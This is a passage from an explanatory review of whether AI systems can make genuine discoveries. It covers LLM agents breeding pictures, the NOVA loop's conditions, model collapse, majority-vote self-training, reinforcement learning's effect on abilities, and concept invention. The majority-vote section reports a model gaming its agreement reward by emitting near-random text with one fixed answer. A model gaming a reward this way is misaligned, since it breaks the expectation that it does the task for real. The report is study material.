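The default model produced pictures almost as recognisable as people's, but its archive was hardly more varied than one made by random choice. The agents repeatedly continued from the same pictures and filled archives with dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than 2.5 Pro and often produced mushrooms over and over. When agents could decide when to publish, they published almost every small variation, so Earle and colleagues fixed the sessions at 20 generations.

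Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices within sessions with random actions raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717 with no loss of recall, though the pictures looked less refined. More randomness made them less recognisable. Even when every choice within a session was random, recall was 0.082, slightly above that of the fully random archive, because the agents still chose which pictures to continue from.

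Memory had a less regular effect. Visual coverage was 0.614 when agents saw one previous step, the default. It fell to 0.527 when they saw only the current 15 pictures, and they often published duplicates. With ten steps it was 0.512, and several archives filled up with soda cans seen from above. It rose to 0.595 when agents saw the whole session, but they were also told to explain how their picture differed from the archive, so the improvement may not come from memory.

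A language model wrote 1,000 short character traits, such as searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and each session used one at random. These personas appear to give the best result, with semantic coverage slightly above the human score, though by less than the margin of error. But between 10% and 20% of the images in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns in which people can't make out anything. Earle and colleagues suspect that the agents followed their personas too readily and judged pictures to fit their assigned taste when they didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions behind the semantic score. If it describes each meaningless pattern differently, the score overstates the archive's variety.

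The experiment shows that a model can apply a standard well enough to steer a long search towards recognisable pictures. It is weaker evidence that the standard was the model's own. The paper describes its agents as having no explicit objective, but their prompt includes the instruction "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is close to what semantic recall measures, and it may have discouraged the strange pictures that led Picbreeder's users to unexpected images.

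The repeated favourites suggest that the agents didn't lose interest in a kind of picture as the archive filled up with it. Losing interest this way would let a fixed judge keep a search moving. But the default agents could no longer see the archive by the time they published, so it isn't clear whether they had a poor sense of novelty or just nothing to compare their pictures with.

The scores for the new archives did not come from human judges, and the view that the human archive is more evocative is Earle and colleagues' own impression. Their model comparison covered only the Gemini and Qwen families. The measures describe a finished archive, so they don't show whether an agent recognised a promising picture or was lucky. A more direct test would show people and models the same 15 pictures, continue the search from each choice under identical conditions, and ask other people to compare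 the descendants.

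## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs

In the rebuilt Picbreeder, the agents' choices changed the archive but never the model. Absolute Zero and its successors also train the model on the results, so a judgement in one round affects what the model produces in the next. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which such a loop keeps finding new things and under which it stops.

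### The NOVA loop

Each round has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model produces $N$ candidates, such as attempted proofs. $Q_t(x)$ is the probability that a single draw in round $t$ gives candidate $x$.
2. **Verify.** A checker accepts or rejects each candidate.
3. **Accumulate.** Accepted candidates join an archive.
4. **Retrain.** The archive changes the model, which gives new probabilities $Q_{t+1}$.

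Suppose there are finitely many valid artifacts and the archive starts without errors. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the loop then finds every valid artifact, with probability 1, if four conditions hold:

- The archive never loses a valid artifact.
- Every valid artifact still missing keeps getting a chance to appear. Its chances in successive rounds must add up to infinity.
- The checker accepts each valid artifact with at least some fixed probability above zero.
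- The checker never accepts an invalid one.

If the chance is one in a million in every round, the chances add up to infinity, so the artifact eventually appears. If the chance halves every round, the sum is finite and the artifact may never appear. The third condition is lenient, because a checker that wrongly rejects 99% of good proofs only slows the loop down. The theorem sets no time limit, so the artifact may appear far too late to be useful.

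### The exploration barrier

A model's support is the set of artifacts that it produces with non-zero probability. Suppose retraining never gives a positive probability to anything that had none. An artifact with probability zero at the start then has probability zero in the next round, and by the same step in every later round. The model never generates it, so the checker never sees it. If $\mathcal K$ is the set of valid artifacts and $\mathcal K_\infty$ the valid ones that the archive ever contains,

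$$\mathcal K_\infty\subseteq \operatorname{supp}(Q_0)\cap\mathcal K$$

The barrier excludes very little in this strict sense, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. So it doesn't prove that a model can't get beyond what it learned from people.

In practice, the relevant measure is effective support, which counts only the artifacts that a model can reach with the available compute. A proof with a probability of one in 1,000 will almost certainly appear within 10,000 samples. A proof with a probability of one in a trillion has a one in 100 million chance of appearing in the same number of samples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls much the same idea "accessible support" and stresses that it depends on the budget as well as the model.

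Effective support can grow during retraining without violating the theorem. If practice on easier proofs raises the probability of the trillion-to-one proof to one in 1,000, the model can now find it. The barrier is exact for strict support, where it hardly matters, but it doesn't determine what happens to effective support. Avestimehr and colleagues also list ways to add support from outside the retraining step, including mutation, combining artifacts, deliberate exploration and human guidance.

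### Lock-in and anchors

Retraining can also make reachable artifacts unreachable. In NOVA's simplest account of retraining, each artifact gets a score $s_t(x)$, which might be 1 if it is in the archive and 0 if it isn't. Retraining multiplies each artifact's probability by $e^{\eta s_t(x)}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the update, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Compare an archived artifact with a valid rival that the loop hasn't found. Let $R_t$ be the rival's probability divided by the archived artifact's, and $\Delta$ the archived artifact's lead in score. The rescaling affects both equally, so it drops out of the ratio:

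$$R_{t+1}=e^{-\eta\Delta}R_t$$

With a score advantage of 1 and an update strength of 0.1, each round multiplies the rival's relative probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. After 100 rounds, it is $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000, of its starting value. The rival's chances now have a finite sum over all rounds, which breaks the second condition, so the rival may never appear even though the model could have produced it at the start.

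An anchor prevents this by pulling every update back towards a fixed distribution $B$, such as the original pretrained model or a store of its original data. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull,

$$Q_{t+1}(x)\propto Q_t(x)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\,B(x)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}\,e^{\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}s_t(x)}$$

Old score advantages now fade as new ones build up. If the model starts at $B$ and scores differ by at most $L$, no artifact's probability ever moves outside this range:

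$$e^{-\eta L/\lambda}B(x)\le Q_t(x)\le e^{\eta L/\lambda}B(x)$$

With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, every artifact keeps at least 37% of its original probability, so the sum of its probabilities over successive rounds is infinite again. But the formula multiplies probabilities, so an artifact that starts at zero stays there. The anchor therefore keeps every artifact the loop could originally produce within reach, but it doesn't make any others possible.

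With these settings, the upper limit also prevents any artifact from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, so the trillion-to-one proof remains extremely unlikely. Making it a billion times more likely would require $\eta L/\lambda$ to be at least 21, and the guaranteed minimum for neglected artifacts would then fall to about a billionth of their original probability. In this account of retraining, the settings that best protect exploration also prevent most of the growth in effective support that retraining might bring.

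### Errors among the discoveries

Few checkers outside formal proof meet the fourth condition. Let $\delta$ be the share of invalid outputs that the checker accepts and $r$ the share of valid ones. If $U$ is the share of outputs that are invalid and $M$ the share that are both valid and new, the proportion of new acceptances that are wrong is about

$$f=\frac{\delta U}{rM+\delta U}$$

provided that new artifacts are rare enough for duplicates within a round not to matter.

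A checker that is good enough early on can become inadequate just because the loop has made progress. Suppose half of the model's outputs are invalid, and the checker accepts 2% of those and all valid work. Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts 100 invalid ones. While 1% of outputs are new and valid, it also accepts 100 of those, so half of the new results it accepts are wrong. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only 0.1% of outputs are new and valid, it accepts 10 of those and still accepts 100 invalid ones, so about 91% of the new results are wrong. Reducing that share to 10% would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.02%, some 90 times lower.

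Retraining can worsen this, since an error in the archive may make the model more likely to repeat it. An anchor limits this effect but doesn't remove the error.

### The cost of further discoveries

NOVA's cost law starts from how often each valid artifact appears among the accepted outputs. Rank the artifacts from most to least frequent, and suppose that the share of the $j$th is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. This is a Zipf distribution, a pattern known from word frequencies. Among $S$ accepted valid outputs, the $j$th artifact appears about $S j^{-\alpha}$ times, which is at least once if $j$ is below about $S^{1/\alpha}$. That is roughly the number of different discoveries, so the cost of making $D$ discoveries is

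$$R(D)=\Theta\!\left(c_{\text{gen}}\,D^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating one candidate and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If $\alpha$ is 2, ten times as many discoveries cost about 100 times as much. If it is 1.2, they cost about 16 times as much.

This result depends mainly on the Zipf pattern. The law also assumes that a steady share of the outputs is valid and accepted, and that the loop isn't close to exhausting the subject. For a loop that retrains the model, Avestimehr and colleagues derive the pattern only when an anchor keeps the model near a distribution that already has it. They acknowledge that other kinds of retraining could follow a different law. They also treat discoveries as separate items and leave out conceptual reframing. In mathematics, a new lemma can make many later theorems much easier to prove, and the effort needed for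 each new discovery might then rise more slowly or even fall for a while.

### Model collapse

In the simplest loop, developers train a model on another model's output, then train a third on the second's, and so on, without checking the outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance that can follow.

Rare patterns are easily lost when a model learns from its own outputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's sentences uses an unusual construction. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model learns only from a sample that misses it and copies the sample's frequencies exactly, that model will never produce the construction, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

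The outcome depends on whether the older data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Position* (2025) adds that real data doesn't need to remain a fixed share of the total. Its share falls towards zero as synthetic data accumulates, yet the error doesn't grow without limit.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses the word "collapse" differently from the earlier result. Its experiments compare a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same amount of purely real data, and it concludes that collapse persists in the mixture unless the synthetic share vanishes. An error can stop growing and still be larger than it would have been with real data alone, so both results can be true, though they seem to conflict.

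Fresh data and filtering also help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds newly collected real data in each round and derives a weight for that data above which collapse doesn't happen. *Spend Wisely* (2025) filters synthetic data with a reward model. Even with this filter, performance improved and then got worse when every round used the same amount of data. When the amount increased each round, performance mostly kept improving, but some runs still declined after very long training.

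### Rewards from majority votes

Some training methods, including R-Zero, replace the checker with agreement among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one.

At its best, the model scored about twice as high on new problems as it had before training. On two of three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the true answers. On the third, with 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. This earns the full reward because the answers always agree with each other.

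He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what this reward does to a single problem. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, one fully optimised round changes its odds to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty for changing the model. This is NOVA's lock-in formula, with agreement as the score and $1/\beta$ as the update strength. If each round doubled the odds, an answer that started at 40% would rise to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, whether or not it was right. Actual training covers only part of that distance in each round.

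He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Its top answer went from wrong to right or right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model just became surer of the answer it already preferred. In longer runs on many problems, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings.

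Models get better at other problems even if the votes only reinforce existing answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how training combines many problems into one update. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Right labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong ones push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Giving the wrong reward to a random 30% of answers left the update's direction intact, but the direction was lost when the same share of errors followed a single rule, such as penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. Training on true answers still gave better final results than training on votes.

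Errors with a common direction may also explain the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) starts from a finding by He and colleagues that majority-vote training was stable on up to 128 problems but went wrong on 512 or more. Some of a model's parameters affect all its answers in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number. Rewards from every problem reinforce such a parameter, while the separate preferences for each problem are reinforced only by rewards from that problem. With more problems, the separate preferences develop more slowly, which gives the common one time to dominate. In a small language model, removing the common direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

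Success also depends on what the model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting produced lasting gains only in models specialised in mathematics, and rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting. He et al. think that external rewards, such as those from compilers and proof checkers, can avoid this limit, and have preliminary evidence of steady improvement.

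### Creating abilities or making them likelier

Even when the reward is based on true answers, training might only make the model more likely to do what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving the base model, which hasn't had this training, more attempts at each problem. They measure pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their trained versions when $k$ is large.

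*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. "Mixed" in the table is a combination of the two models.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

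In the mixture, the base model generates the text, except that the trained model's most likely next token is used wherever it differs from the base model's, which happens at about 4% of positions. These few tokens were enough to recover about 90% of the gain on a first attempt. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut the score on a first attempt from 10% to 4.5%. Training seems mostly to have improved the model's choices at particular points in the text.

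The mixture's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model isn't. Training made the model's answers less varied, and the mixture kept more of their original variety. A trained model can therefore do worse at high $k$ even though its individual choices are better.

Two other studies suggest that new abilities are uncommon. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. This test can overcount new knowledge, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Even so, such gains were rare.

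The evidence for new abilities comes mainly from tasks that combine skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before training, they solved almost none of the tasks that combined features in ways they hadn't practised, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Afterwards, they solved 60% to 70%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three operations. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by an average of 40% on unfamiliar chains of up to eight. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the gain was largest when the model had seen a little of the harder material in pretraining. The gain was more than 22 points when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, so reinforcement learning did more than improve reliability.

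*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new chains of reasoning out of steps the model could already take, which offers a way to connect the two sets of results. Suppose a problem needs ten independent steps. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If practice on simpler problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Li and Liu would count this as creating an ability, because they reserve that term for a change in what a model can reach within its budget, and the whole solution was out of reach before.

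Training method matters too, but no single factor explains when new abilities appear. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning expands pass@$k$ when applied directly to a base model, and that the narrowing is largely a side effect of earlier supervised fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues also trained their model directly from the base, and its lead still disappeared at 256 attempts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that pass@1024 for a trillion-parameter model rose early in training, then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

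In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the trained models still solved almost no problems involving a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. This result supports the critics of generative AI, whichever side is right about mathematics problems.

### Whether a closed system can gain information

There is also a general argument that a model can't learn anything new from its own outputs. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $W$ be some unknown fact about the world, $X$ the available data and $Y$ anything that somebody computes from $X$ alone. Then

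$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a hidden coin shows heads, no amount of further thought about that evidence can reveal which side is up. A model trained only on $X$ can't get past this limit by writing more text and training on it.

The inequality applies only to closed systems. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that a checker, an environment or a fixed reference can bring in information the model didn't have. Random sampling adds no such information, because random numbers are unrelated to the unknown fact. A loop that receives laboratory results is therefore open, while majority voting on a fixed set of problems is closed.

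But majority voting did improve the models for a while. This is consistent with the inequality, which doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. For example, the number 8,051 determines its factors, but finding them takes computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts that computation can make more of a fixed amount of information usable without adding to it.

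Self-play is the best example of a model learning from its own outputs. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about good play from watching a program play itself. Real observers have limited computing power, so they can still learn from these games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) cites AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies through self-play, and proposes a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

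*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to language models. To keep improving, a model has to keep producing data with structure it hasn't learned but can learn with its size and compute. It learns nothing new from data that are too simple, and data that are too complex look random to it. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness excludes repeating patterns and random digits for similar reasons.

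The closed-system argument is therefore sound for facts that the data don't determine, such as the value of a constant nobody has measured. It is much weaker in mathematics and in games with known rules, where the answers follow from the axioms or rules the system already has. Avestimehr and colleagues leave open whether the information in a system's initial data limits how many discoveries it can make. A simple limit of this kind seems unlikely in mathematics, because a few axioms can imply infinitely many theorems.

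## Whether models can invent new concepts

Mathematicians reach most theorems through concepts that don't appear in the axioms. The axioms of arithmetic don't include the word "prime", for example, but number theory would be almost unworkable without the concept. The fourth premise of the case against generative AI is that a model can't make a lasting change to its concepts. This combines two claims that need separate evidence: that a model can't form a useful new concept, and that it couldn't keep one if it did.

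### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap covers both claims. They also propose a test of whether a new primitive is worth having. Take a family of tasks $F$ and a limited search budget $B$. Let $L^B(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the system can find within the budget, and $L'^B(f)$ the same length after it adds a primitive $\pi$. If $c(\pi)$ is the length of the primitive's own definition, the first condition is

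$$c(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L'^B(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L^B(f)$$

Suppose a system has ten solutions of 50 symbols each, 500 in total. A new primitive takes 30 symbols to define and shortens every solution to 20, so the total falls to 30 + 200 = 230. With only one task, the total would have stayed at 30 + 20 = 50, which is why Cao and Yang insist on a family of tasks.

The second condition is that the primitive lets the system solve some tasks within the budget that it couldn't before. Cao and Yang count an unsolved task as infinitely long, which makes their first condition nearly uninformative. If the system can solve an eleventh task only with the new primitive, the old total is infinite, so the first condition holds even if the primitive takes a million symbols to define. If a twelfth task stays unsolved even with the primitive, both totals are infinite, and the first condition fails however much the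 primitive helps elsewhere.

One fix is to count each unsolved task as a fixed length, longer than any solution the search could find. If that length is 200 symbols, the twelve tasks initially total 900, with 500 for the ten solved tasks and 400 for the two unsolved ones. Suppose a primitive with a 30-symbol definition shortens the ten solutions to 200 symbols in total and allows the eleventh task to be solved in 60. The twelfth, still unsolved, counts as 200, so the new total is 30 + 200 + 60 + 200 = 490. If the definition took 440 symbols or more, the primitive would rightly be rejected, because the total would not fall below 900.

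The test is also less strict than the surrounding argument, which contrasts invention with recombination. Cao and Yang define the primitive using the old vocabulary, so a recombination can pass if it makes new solutions reachable.

Their example of a harder case is a model with no mathematical training that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and keep it for later use, and say that no current system does this. Something like the first step, forming the concept, has happened in image recognition. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects had units that each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, though nobody had trained it to count. But the network had no way to name this pattern or use it in a new kind of task.

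### Programs that extend their own vocabulary

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, passes both of Cao and Yang's conditions in narrow subjects. It starts with some basic functions and a set of tasks, such as examples of lists before and after somebody has sorted them. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Solve.** It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network guides the search by predicting which functions each task needs.
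2. **Abstract.** It looks for pieces that the solutions share. A piece becomes a new library function if adding it shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. **Dream.** It writes random programs with the larger library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network on these and on the tasks it has solved.

New functions can use earlier ones. While working on lists, DreamCoder built a function that finds the <i>n</i>th largest number. Its sorting program calls that function for each position in turn. The same program written with only the starting functions would need 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. In another experiment, they gave the system 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with general functions for handling lists. It built its own functions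 for vector arithmetic, used them to write the laws, and solved 93% of the tasks after eight rounds.

Stitch, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues (2023), does only the abstraction step. Given the expressions 3 × 3 + 1 and 7 × 7 + 1, it could extract the function <i>x</i> × <i>x</i> + 1. It starts from a pattern made of blanks, fills in one blank at a time, and abandons any pattern that can't shorten the programs more than the best one found so far. Bowers and colleagues found that it ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries that compressed the programs at least as well.

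These are clear cases of software inventing units and reusing them. Cao and Yang accept this but point out that people supplied the formal language, the tasks and the test of success. By contrast, *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems in which language models collected tools for mathematics problems, and found that the models hardly ever reused them. The gains seemed to come from correcting errors and comparing several answers. Those systems failed the first condition, because a tool that solves only one problem has no later uses to justify adding it.

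### Keeping a concept after the conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a "glim" is a whole number divisible by the sum of its digits. The model can use the definition in its context to work out that 12 is a glim and 13 isn't. Processing the definition produces temporary numbers, called activations, but doesn't change the model's weights, so the definition doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

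A saved note can restore the definition, but a program has to fetch the right note at the right time, and the model has to work out the definition's consequences again unless somebody saved those too. Retraining puts the definition into the weights, so no program has to fetch it.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write the material for its own retraining. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers, so it learned to write better notes. In tests with one passage at a time, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly at first and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. With its own notes, it answered 39.7% correctly before it had learned to write better ones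 and 47.0% afterwards, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

So a model can help make a lasting change to its own weights, and the strict form of premise 4 doesn't hold for this system. But the change consisted of facts from passages written by people, who also wrote the questions. The model also did worse on earlier passages as it trained on later ones. A system that gathers concepts over years would need to avoid this forgetting or keep its concepts outside the weights, as DreamCoder does.

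### Fractured representations

Training may also store old concepts in a form that is hard to build on. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. A representation is fractured if a network stores one idea as several unconnected pieces, and entangled if ideas that should be independent interfere with one another.

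Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a site where visitors bred pictures drawn by small neural networks. For each of three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, they trained another network of the same structure to reproduce it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The evolved and trained networks drew almost identical pictures but worked very differently inside. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open the mouth and changing another could close an eye, while the skull stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. The evolved network also used a single representation for both sides of the symmetrical skull, whereas the trained one largely built each side separately.

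If large models are like the network trained to draw the skull, they may give the right answers and still be poor at invention, because no single part of them controls a feature such as the mouth. But going from that network to large models is a big leap. Kumar and colleagues analysed three pictures and very small networks. Each trained network saw only one picture, so nothing rewarded it for finding structure that other pictures share. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, had selected over many generations from pictures that changed in interesting ways. Kumar and colleagues also give examples of odd failures in large models, but these could have other causes. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that parts of a Claude model responded to the same concept in several languages, which is the opposite of fracture.

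A result from simulated astronomy is more worrying. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They trained a model of orbits on many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A single shared law would have been worth learning because it would have helped with every task, but training didn't find it.

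### Einstein and the leap to new axioms

Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the leap to new axioms has six steps:

1. Science needs new axioms as well as conclusions from old ones. Einstein described a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences, and checks those against experience.
2. Induction, which finds general rules in data, couldn't have produced general relativity.
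3. Deduction couldn't have produced its axioms either, because a deduction has to start from axioms.
4. That leaves abduction, which proposes something new that would explain a surprising result.
5. Einstein's abduction depended on imagining a physical experience.
6. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they can't make the leap.

Zahavy supports step 2 by arguing that Newton's theory left almost no prediction error to reduce. Zahavy adds that a system trying to compress the data would probably have kept Newton's law and added a hidden planet to explain Mercury's orbit, as astronomers of the time did, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes anything simpler.

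But a system can try to reduce things other than prediction error. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with theories in which influences spread through fields. Zahavy says this conflict motivated Einstein and thinks an AI could plausibly find such inconsistencies by searching the literature. Step 2 therefore rules out discovery by fitting observations, but a system that looked for contradictions between theories could have started from this one.

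Zahavy also concedes that a modern model could plausibly deduce the rest of general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. Einstein took about two years to return to the right approach.

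The origin of the assumptions, especially the equivalence principle, is still in dispute. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects the physicist releases all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy thinks an AI would need a simulated world where it could try such experiments itself, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable. Zahavy intends the proposal for the physical sciences and accepts that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

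The inference from step 5 to step 6 is the weakest, because how one physicist found one theory doesn't show that finding a new axiom always requires a body.

### Planck, Feynman and discovery without a body

Max Planck's work on heat radiation is the main counterexample in Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Classical physics implied that a hot object gives off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size

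$$E=h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. At high frequencies the packets are too large for the available heat, so the radiation dies away. Planck got there by calculation, without imagining what anything felt like.

Planck's discovery is a good objection to step 5 as a general rule, but a weaker example of a leap without data, which is how Balani and Panda also use it. It began with something close to induction, since Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements and only then looked for assumptions that would explain it. The classical theory's prediction of infinite energy became a famous problem later.

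Balani and Panda argue that what models lack is physical consequences for their errors. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while the uncertainty of its outputs hardly rose. That is evidence of poor calibration, but it doesn't show that a system must face physical consequences for its mistakes before it can drop a theory. Planck departed from classical physics, and it isn't clear what physical consequences its errors had for him.

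They also report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations another way. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a particle called the graviton, and deduced most of the rest. This shows that the equations can be derived without the elevator. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915, so Einstein couldn't have derived them this way, and neither could an AI with only his sources.

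In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) argues that one kind of abduction needs no body, namely recognising that two structures from different fields are the same. Diagrams can help, because different fields often draw the same mathematics in the same way. Researchers who study gravitational waves and those who map the mass of the universe both draw certain quantities as short lines without arrowheads, because half a turn leaves these quantities unchanged. But their technical vocabularies share little that would lead a search engine from one field to the other.

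Farmer describes a model that can read images and was given a figure from a theory of the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the theory's central equations matched a known method for mapping mass from distorted images of galaxies, then verified the match. If the prompt contained no hint, this one case is enough to refute the claim that no system without a body can perform abduction. Farmer doesn't claim that the case shows how often models can do this, and proposes a benchmark to find out.

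The model in this case connected two structures that people had already invented, so it added no new primitive. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may have been a similar discovery, because it equates the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity acts on. If so, Einstein's leap was at least partly a recombination of existing concepts.

### Several routes to new mathematics

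Zahavy expects the leap to be the same in every subject, with only the simulation changing. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, thinks that mathematicians have arrived at new concepts in at least four different ways:

- **Studying a practice.** Alan Turing turned the work of a human clerk who follows written rules into a mathematical object, the Turing machine.
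- **Borrowing from science.** Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell abstract dynamical systems apart.
- **Solving a problem.** Évariste Galois asked which equations have solutions in terms of roots, and his answer led to group theory.
- **Connecting distant fields.**

Gangloff expects that skill at one of these will not carry over to the others. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have done well at a limited form of problem solving, in which the problem already specifies what kind of object to look for. Turing had no such specification, and had to decide that a clerk's routine was worth formalising before anyone could compare ways of formalising it. A program could score proposed formalisations by how many interesting theorems they lead to, but Gangloff argues that something must first choose what to formalise. He is more hopeful about borrowing from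 science, if an AI can experiment in a simulated world and notice which quantities stay constant.

As Gangloff says, the claim that current systems only recombine is a conjecture based on what they have produced so far, so new results can change it. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan saw a real conceptual advance in the refutation because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. The refutation still relied on ideas from the existing literature. This is evidence that models can form modest concepts while solving a problem, which is a much smaller step than founding group theory.

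### Giving up the obvious answer

Much of this debate is about famous scientists, whose work can't be repeated under controlled conditions. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) introduces a test for one part of inventing a concept, giving up a natural assumption when it can't be right.

Their simplest puzzle has three sets. The first and last contain one element each, and the model has to fill in the middle set and the arrows between the sets. The middle set also has an operation that returns every element to its place when applied twice and doesn't move the element that the incoming arrow points to. Under these rules alone, the obvious answer is a middle set with one element and an operation that does nothing. But two further rules require the operation to move something and limit the middle set to three elements. The only structure that fits has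 one element that stays in place and two that swap. To find it, the model has to add two elements that don't appear in the data.

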